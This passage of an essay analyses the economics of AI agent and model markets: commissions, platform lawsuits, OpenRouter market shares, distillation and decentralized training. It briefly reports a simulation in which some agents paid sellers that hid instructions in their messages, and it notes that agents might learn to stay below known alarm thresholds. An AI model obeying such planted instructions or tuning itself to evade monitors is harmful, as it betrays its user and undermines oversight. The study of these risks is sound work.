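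Such fees could influence what an agent recommends. Suppose two hotels each charge $200 for a room, and Ana values the first room at $220 and the second at $215. The first hotel pays the agent's owner 3% of the price, and the second pays 10%. If the agent recommends the second hotel, Ana gets $5 less value and the owner earns an extra $14. She would probably never notice such a small difference. Charging all sellers the same rate would remove this incentive, although the owner would still earn more when Ana books a more expensive room.

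Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta promised to keep users' conversations away from advertising. The promise doesn't cover commissions on sales.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot, an AI agent, that notices a rise in its user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. Internet providers in that search are competing to be chosen by the dot as much as by the customer. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that a dot can sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's password manager or from 1Password, an independent one. Some users can also approve purchases through a ChatGPT feature called Wallet. One company can therefore own the agent that recommends a provider, the password manager and the means of payment.

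This combination makes it harder to leave. A Dot also learns its user's preferences, so a customer who switches to Muse after a year would have to teach a new agent from the beginning. At work, many people won't actively choose an agent, because OpenAI turns Dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

Neely expects the money in agent commerce to go to whoever runs discovery, sets default permissions and sees what happens in each session. Companies can hold these positions even if the protocol is free to use. Session data is valuable because a company that sees it across thousands of shops can detect changes in demand that no single shop can.

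Ownership matters for routers too, because the owner can decide which developers' models a router uses. OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models from different developers through one connection, so a new developer can reach customers as soon as OpenRouter lists its model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router chose only among OpenAI's own models, so however well it chose, it could not send work to another firm.

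Competition between agents limits their owners' power. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made Dots available on a cheaper subscription while competing with Muse. If one agent kept recommending worse hotels, some customers would eventually switch. Customers can also ask two agents about an expensive purchase. Popular sellers have power too, because an agent that can't buy from a large shop is less useful.

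### Whether platforms may shut agents out

Amazon used that power in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was doing the shopping. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon's real aim was to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

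In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only Comet, Perplexity's browser running on the shopper's own machine, contacts Amazon. The court treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the shopper was accessing the site, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian computer-crime laws it had relied on.

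MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". They left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still set terms of use for its own site. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans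 to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents.

Muse may also have a weaker legal position than Comet. Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that presumably runs in Meta's data centres. If Meta's machines contact Amazon directly, a court might find it harder to conclude that only the shopper accessed the site.

Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food-delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves seems reasonable, since a shop can't hold anyone responsible for an agent it doesn't recognise. A common standard for identifying agents would meet that demand without a ban.

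But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon put its own AI assistant in its search bar by default in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). It has also built "Buy for Me", an experimental agent that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*).

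Competition authorities have so far been most active in a case where Meta excluded rivals. In late 2025 Meta changed the business terms of WhatsApp, its messaging service, to bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants while keeping its own. The European Commission opened an investigation that December, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the exclusion broke EU competition rules.

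The Ninth Circuit had to decide who accesses a computer, whereas these authorities asked whether a dominant company was using one product to protect another. Under the authorities' approach, a small hotel could block any agent it chose, but a very large platform might need a better reason. The same approach could apply to a dominant agent that refused to deal with certain sellers.

### What happens in a simulated market

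Researchers can study some of these problems without waiting for real markets to grow. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. A customer might want particular dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers had decided what each customer valued, so they could compare the agents' choices with the best available options.

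The strongest models came close to the best outcome when the search gave them suitable businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Some models also paid sellers that hid instructions in their messages, while others resisted.

The preference for first offers could hurt small suppliers. A large company can pay for servers that answer at once, while a family hotel's agent may take several seconds. Whoever ranks the search results would also have great influence, because the businesses at the top are likely to receive the first messages. A marketplace could reduce the bias by holding all proposals for a short time, such as ten seconds, then delivering them together in random order. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier,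 and newer ones may favor first offers less, so the direction of the bias is more useful than its exact size.

### DeepMind's market rules and what they would cost

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for markets of agents, mainly to prevent accidents, fraud and sudden growth in the agents' collective abilities. The rules would apply, for example, to the Porto freight firm from earlier sections if it sold the use of its customs agent.

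The firm would first register the agent in a central directory, under a cryptographic identity tied to the firm's legal identity. It would declare a role for the agent, such as "customs adviser", which would limit the tools and data the agent could use. The market would be insulated from the rest of the internet, so the agent would get outside information through approved gateways. A person would check consequential outputs, such as a customs declaration, before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people could not keep up if there were too many outputs.

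Each decision would go into a ledger in which every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone altered an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. Investigators could also use the ledger to trace a wrong declaration back through all the agents involved. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity became dangerously fast. Independent human overseers could investigate and intervene. They would keep some alarm thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

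A reputation system would record how well the agent performed. For important jobs, the firm would also deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that its agent was malicious or negligent.

These rules could help a small supplier. Without them, a cautious customer would probably choose a famous company, because it has a brand to protect. A reliable record and a bond give the customer a reason to trust a firm it has never heard of. Certificates could also help careful suppliers charge more. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so if customers can't tell which agents are safe, careless suppliers win business by charging less.

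However, a new firm needs time to build a record. Suppose customers want to be confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that failed exactly 1% of the time would complete n jobs in a row without failing with probability

0.99ⁿ

This falls below 5% at 299 jobs. At three jobs a day, the Porto firm would need about 100 days without a failure. A supplier with 3,000 jobs a day could reach the same number in under two and a half hours. If customers demanded a failure rate below 0.1%, they would want about 3,000 successful jobs, which would take the Porto firm almost three years.

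Bonds would also cost the small firm more. If each shipment required a $2,000 bond for 30 days, three shipments a day would tie up $180,000. The firm would pay about $20 in interest per shipment if it borrowed at 12%, compared with about $8 for a large company that could borrow at 5%. Insurance might be cheaper than a bond, but an insurer would probably charge more to cover a new agent because it would have little evidence about it.

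Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want disclosure rules to depend on a supplier's size, and they suggest that licensed private auditors could compete to certify agents. They also want limits on how much compute and power any one orchestrator or owner can accumulate. A market could also help by letting newcomers start with low-risk jobs that need only small bonds.

They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to prevent agents from flooding the market with messages, but this could work against these aims. If a job took 40 messages between firms, a tax of a tenth of a cent per message would add 4 cents, which could nearly double the price of a 5-cent job. A company that did the whole job with its own agents might keep the messages inside its own system and pay no tax. The tax would then encourage firms to merge or do more work themselves, unless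 it applied to internal messages too.

For the rules to work, somebody also has to run the directory, the ledger and the system of penalties. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests could take control of these central functions. A shopping agent's owner can rank the Porto firm second, but whoever controlled the directory could remove it from the market altogether.

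## Which firms earn the returns

When an insurer pays an AI service to sort its letters, several companies may share the money. One designs the chips, another owns the data centre, and a third trained the model. A fourth may run that model on rented machines, a fifth may route requests to it, and a sixth sells the finished service. How much each keeps depends largely on how easily the others could replace it. One company can also do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, trains Gemini and sells applications built on it.

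### Chips and data centres

Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips in AI data centres. In its financial year to January 2025 it reported revenue of $130.5 billion and a gross margin of 75%, so it kept three-quarters of each dollar of sales after direct production costs. Most customers find it hard to switch because they have built their software around Nvidia's chips. The largest AI companies have more choice. Google trains models on chips it designed, and Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested $8 billion, agreed to train models on Amazon's chips.

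Data centres also have few large owners. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total covers buildings, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. Construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

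Customers have spent much less so far. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI this year, more than four times the previous year's total. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.) The five companies' commitments are about 17 times that figure. The comparison is rough because the commitments run for many years and the same data centres also serve consumers and advertisers. Still, the companies are clearly counting on much more growth.

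They also bear a risk that Nvidia mostly avoids, because it is paid when it sells the chips. Suppose $10 billion of equipment lasts five years and earns $2.5 billion a year above running costs. The owner ends up $2.5 billion ahead, before interest. If those earnings halve after the second year, the equipment earns $8.75 billion in total, and the owner loses $1.25 billion.

Customers can change data centres more easily than they can change chips, at least for everyday use. Training a frontier model takes a very large group of connected machines, but a developer can spread ordinary requests among many sites. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that running models uses about two-thirds of all AI compute, up from a third in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, so a business can often switch cloud providers and keep using the same model.

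### Many models, few large earners

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the model layer. It uses daily prices and usage from the model router OpenRouter, company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025, and an index of model ability that combines eight benchmarks. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a journal version based on the OpenRouter data.

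The number of models ever offered on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and the number of developers rose from 43 to 85. Almost all the new developers released open-weight models. By December there were 75 open-weight developers and only 10 closed ones, and the number of closed developers had not changed since April.

Within two years, the price of a model about as able as GPT-4 fell to roughly a thousandth of what it had been. The journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the fall to better designs that need less computation, more efficient hardware, and competition. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, because they kept switching to more capable models. In January the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on the ability index, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44.

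Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same measured ability, and the paper's separate estimates range from 85% to 91%. This discount seems smaller near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

Despite the discount, open-weight models consistently had less than 30% of tokens, according to the 2025 paper's introduction. However, the paper's own chart shows their share rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% in December. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that their share has since grown, from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. There was a similar shift on a second platform, Vercel, where their share reached 56% in August,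 according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter in November, far more than their share of tokens. This implies that the average closed token cost about ten times as much as the average open-weight one. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI models, estimated how a few developers fared over the four weeks to mid-April.

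| Developer | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 45.8% | $7.78 |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.3% | $5.23 |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.4% | $1.16 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.45 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.7% | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% | $0.31 |

Anthropic and Alibaba processed almost the same number of tokens, but Anthropic's customers paid nearly ten times as much for them. Closed developers' sales grew in absolute terms despite competition from open-weight rivals. Total spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, so closed models' sales there would have grown about sixfold even if they had accounted for all spending at the start of the year. Outside OpenRouter, Activant reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. These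 figures are revenues, and a developer can still lose money because of training costs.

### Leaders that do not last

The developer of the most popular model is in a weak position unless it keeps replacing that model. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point that year.

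The most used models kept changing. In the first week of December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast led OpenRouter with 12% of tokens. By April 2026, all of xAI's models together had 1%, according to CodeSOTA. Tunguz, a venture investor, describes similar changes among open-weight models, where MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek and were then overtaken by models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek later recovered. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026, one of its models processed six times as many tokens as the second most used model, though its usage had dropped by 28%.

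A market with fast turnover can still be highly concentrated at any one time. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about the same as a market with two or three equal suppliers. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market with two suppliers in which one has an 89% share.

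The platform was less concentrated than most individual uses, because different developers led in different uses. Customers also wanted different levels of ability. Programmers used models with an average index score of 0.51, while models used for translation averaged 0.32 and cost $0.17 per million input tokens. This leaves room for several developers, including some that don't have the best model. A firm with one speciality has less protection, because it may already face a single large rival in that use.

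### Running and routing other developers' models

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. OpenRouter listed 131 companies that run models, up from 78 a year earlier. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models were each available from at least ten companies. Most closed models were available from only one, and when several companies sold the same closed model, they nearly always charged the same price.

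Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between hosts of identical weights, with faster hosts tending to charge more. They also estimated that a 1% increase in one host's price for a given model was associated with 1.11% less usage. At that rate, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens but takes in only 1% more money, while its computing costs rise. Price cuts therefore look unattractive in the short run. However, this is weak evidence that hosts can keep high margins, because customers have more time to switch over a longer period and OpenRouter's own software makes some of the choices between hosts.

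Some hosts have grown large. Activant reports that Together AI and Fireworks, which specialise in running models, have each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. The big cloud providers compete with them and also sell closed models. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 26 August two services on Amazon's cloud together billed OpenRouter customers $3.2 million, about as much as OpenAI did. Amazon's share of this depends on its contracts with the models' developers.

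Routers keep a much smaller part of what customers pay. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July 2026 at $140 million. It charges most customers 5.5% when they buy credit, so customers were probably spending about $2.5 billion a year through it. A percentage fee also brings in less per token when models get cheaper. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% in four months as customers moved to Chinese open-weight models. If it raised the fee much, large customers could connect to the developers directly or use a competitor such as Vercel.

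### How many suppliers a customer uses

Multi-homing means using several suppliers of the same kind of product, as when a driver finds passengers through both Uber and Lyft. It affects suppliers' profits because a customer who already uses two can move work between them as soon as one raises its price.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found plenty of multi-homing, or use of several models, in four popular applications on OpenRouter, two for programming and two for chatting with invented characters. Both programming tools used Claude most, but Gemini and DeepSeek also had substantial shares. In the Azure records, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025, but most of these companies still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues concluded that these companies were mainly experimenting.

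Both findings can be true. An application with thousands of users can use many models even if each user sticks to one. The Azure records also count models, not suppliers. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a company that moved from one OpenAI model to another would count as using two, while a company that bought Claude elsewhere would appear to use only OpenAI. The study is therefore good evidence that companies settle on a favourite model, but it can't show how many had a second supplier ready.

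### What routing platforms leave out

OpenRouter's customers have chosen a product whose main attraction is easy switching. Many are young companies that write software, and programming made up nearly half of recent usage in the 2025 study. The platform's data don't cover people using ChatGPT, large companies that buy directly from a developer, or hospitals that run open-weight models on their own machines. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less.

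OpenRouter's data leave out direct contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI, which would raise the closed share, and privately run models, which would raise the open-weight share. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the data are a better guide to how customers react when a new model appears than to any developer's share of the world market.

Token counts may also be a poor measure of how much useful work each developer's models do, because an AI agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026 the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for one from a person. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests. Much of the growth in open-weight usage could therefore come from agents resending earlier text, which is cheap.

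Average prices fell from $0.88 per million tokens in early January to $0.14 in late November, partly because suppliers charge much less for rereading text that they have recently processed and stored. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's study, attributes 33% of the fall to this discount and 28% to customers choosing cheaper open-weight models.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

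Nagle and Yue found that many customers were paying more for models that scored worse. In the summer of 2025, for example, the open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science (75% to 67%) and programming (52% to 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if customers had always switched to an open-weight model that was both cheaper and better on the benchmark. At that rate, customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

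That estimate depends on benchmarks measuring everything customers want. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that closed models may be safer or more reliable in daily use, and that customers can hold a large supplier responsible when things go wrong. They also list less sensible reasons for choosing closed models. Some managers believe that a Chinese model will send their data to China even when it runs on an American company's machines, and others choose a famous brand because nobody will blame them for it.

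Switching costs are another possibility. OpenRouter customers can change models by changing a name in a line of code, but they may still need to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nearly all its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly any from other developers' models. This could mean that Claude's users find its successors easy to adopt, or that they like how Claude works. Fradkin noted that Claude 3.7 kept its users although it cost $3 per million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and did better on a well-known programming test (72.9% to 60.4%).

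In a supervised student study, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) used 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, up to February 2026, to measure how much open-weight and closed models compete with each other. When a product's price rose by 10%, usage of a typical competitor in the same group rose by about 1.3%, while usage of a typical competitor in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. The effect within a group could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 49 times the effect across groups, and even 10 times is a wide separation. However, Lisk chose the two groups in advance, and open-weight models are also mostly the cheap ones, so the result may partly reflect a division between cheap and expensive models.

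If brand loyalty and misconceptions had been the main obstacles to using open-weight models, their share of tokens would probably not have risen from 31% to 78% within a year. OpenRouter's explanation is that early in 2026 only a few developers had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models then became good enough. This suggests that the older benchmarks did not measure an ability that customers cared about. I think unmeasured quality explains more of the premium on closed models than ignorance does, and that Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion is best read as an upper limit on what customers were wasting.

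### When a leading developer enters the market

Firms that sell applications are the most exposed, because the developers that supply their models can also sell to their customers. Investors valued Jasper, which sold an AI writing tool built on OpenAI's models, at $1.5 billion in October 2022. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave everyone the general ability Jasper depended on and did much of the same work for free. By the following summer, Jasper was laying off staff.

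Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. Anthropic withdrew that access after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition, which makes the Devin programming agent, bought what remained. The founders and investors profited, but Windsurf stopped being an independent supplier even though its product had many users.

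Something similar happened with chips in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running models quickly, and hired its founder. A specialist can therefore earn a large return from a good idea without becoming a lasting competitor.

The results in 2026 were mixed. In February Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and AI built on them, fell by more than a tenth in a day. The fall shows what investors feared, not that law firms had cancelled their subscriptions. A legal database is also much harder to copy than a writing tool. But Cursor stayed in business while competing with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly by training its own model from Moonshot's open weights. Together AI and Fireworks also grew while Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold similar services.

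These cases are few, and I chose them because they are well known, so we can't use them to estimate how often specialists survive. They do suggest some factors that may matter. Jasper's customers could get nearly the same thing from its supplier, and Windsurf could not count on access to its most important model. Cursor had many users and found another source for its model. The specialised hosts can run whichever open-weight model is popular at the time, so they don't depend on any one developer.

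There may be room for many more such firms. In the journal version of their study, as quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues describe applications as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries. A hospital that wants an AI diagnostic tool also has to redesign its clinical work, get regulatory approval and settle who is liable for mistakes. A specialist that handles all this sells much more than access to a model, and a new release from OpenAI would not make its work obsolete.

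### The firms an ecosystem favours

Customers have been among the largest winners so far. They have received most of the savings from competition and better engineering, and the trend seems to be continuing. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use on the platform rose by 39% over the four weeks to mid-November while spending stayed flat.

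Among suppliers, the evidence of earning the returns is strongest for Nvidia, which publishes its profits and has few rivals. A few developers of closed models collect most of the measurable revenue from models, but their lead lasts only as long as they keep releasing models that customers will pay extra for. Hosts and routers can grow very quickly while earning only small fees. Application firms do best when they have something the model developer lacks, such as records or a trusted place in a customer's work, and can switch models easily.

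The five infrastructure companies are harder to judge. They can gain from an ecosystem even if their own models do badly, because a host needs chips and electricity whether it runs DeepSeek or Kimi. The 85 developers and 131 hosts may therefore compete for customers while all paying these few companies, directly or indirectly. But the infrastructure companies have promised $3 trillion before knowing how much revenue they will get. If prices per token keep falling by 84% a year, customers will have to use more than six times as many tokens each year to keep revenue constant.

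## How capability spreads from leading developers to others

A developer of closed models can charge a premium only until someone else offers the same capability. Rivals and customers can get that capability in six main ways, and each gives them something different.

| Channel | What the receiver gets | What it lacks | Main cost | How the source can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Use of the model | The weights | A price per token | Block customers or withdraw the model |
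| Open-weight release | A copy it can modify | Usually the training data | Chips to run the copy | Keep the weights private |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skills | The weights and safeguards | Buying answers and training on them | Block accounts and hide reasoning |
| Published research | Methods | Data and failed experiments | Its own training run | Stop publishing |
| Movement of staff | Unwritten know-how | Chips, code and data | Salaries | Pay more and tell each employee less |
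| Cheaper training | An ability that used to cost more | The newest abilities | A smaller training run | Keep its own savings secret |

### Renting and downloading

Paid access is the fastest channel, because customers can use a new model on the day it goes on sale. But the developer can cut a customer off, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

An open-weight release is more lasting because no provider can change or retire that version. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as a benefit, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt a model.

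Businesses that run open-weight models themselves still need hardware. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it fills more than a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter. That takes a server full of data-centre chips, though a business can rent one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less.

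Downloading a model also doesn't give a company the developer's customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users. The developer of an open-weight model gets little of this feedback, because other companies run the copies.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distil a rival's model, a developer might collect that model's solutions to 100,000 programming problems, run the code and train its own model on the solutions that pass. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from and compute for the extra training. Leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

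Most leading developers forbid rivals to distill their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, the total would be about $800,000, far less than the cost of a frontier training run.

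In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation against six named companies, describing distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically when one route closed.

The agencies say this greatly shortened development, but give outsiders no way to check by how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the extracted answers.

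A developer can block suspicious accounts, refuse customers in some countries and hide its model's intermediate reasoning. These measures have limits because honest customers still need answers. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a rival can buy conversations that other people have had with the model, which is much harder to stop than a campaign in which the rival queries the model itself.

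Channels can also combine. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out a few weeks before Anthropic accused Moonshot. If the accusation is right, some of Claude's skill may have reached Cursor's competing product through Kimi K2.5.

### Papers and people

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone with enough compute could use it. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had taught its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Such papers save rivals years of searching for a method, but they rarely include the training data or failed experiments. Leading developers now publish far fewer of them.

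Employees who change jobs take with them some of the knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to recognise early that a training run is going wrong. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take code or data, but they still remember what they learned. California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so developers there have to rely on high pay, confidentiality agreements and limits on what each employee knows. The new employer still has to supply the chips needed to use what a recruit knows.

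### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls as chips improve and researchers find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch's general index and took 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. Part of that saving may have come from distillation, since the three agencies say DeepSeek used American models' answers to train V3.

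Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, gets more performance for its money (the performance effect). Developers that invest heavily can therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

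Suppose a leader spends k times as much on training as a follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. If both budgets stay the same, the follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

gᵗ = k, so t = ln k / ln g

With k = 10 and g = 3, the follower needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's current level. By then the leader's money also buys ten times as much, so the leader is as far ahead as before. With k = 2 and the same g, the lag is about seven and a half months.

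Real followers have caught up faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. With g = 3, the formula puts Kimi K2.5 about 2.2 years behind GPT-5. It came out less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have had unusually efficient methods. Even so, the gap between the predicted and actual lag is large enough to suggest that more efficient training was not the only channel.

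The performance effect also matters less for tasks with a ceiling. Once all the leading models can solve every problem in a school mathematics test, better training can't raise their scores. Contests such as financial trading or cyberattack and defence may never have a ceiling, because the result depends on being better than an opponent.

### Training on many owners' machines

Developers who can't afford a data centre could pool their computers. The resulting model would belong in the top right-hand cell of the table of parts and owners, because it would have one part and many owners. The main obstacle is communication between the computers.

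In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their changes before the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the sending alone would take more than three and a half years.

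Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a solution in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each participant trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the participants average their changes. If they do this every 500 steps, the time spent sending data in this example falls to under three days. Compressing the changes reduces it further. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so waiting too long harms the result.

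The largest decentralized training runs have grown quickly from a small base. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, was the largest such run up to then, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as many and GPT-5 about 140 times as many. Both are older than the leading models of late 2026, which probably took even more.

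Participants also need far more memory than a home computer has. With this method, each one usually holds a full copy of the model and the optimiser's working figures, which takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or more than a terabyte for Covenant-72B. When strangers can join, the organisers also have to detect those who send useless or harmful changes to the model. For now, pooled training lets small organisations build a respectable model together, but it doesn't bring them near the frontier.

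### How to measure an imitation lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to count back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first closed model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

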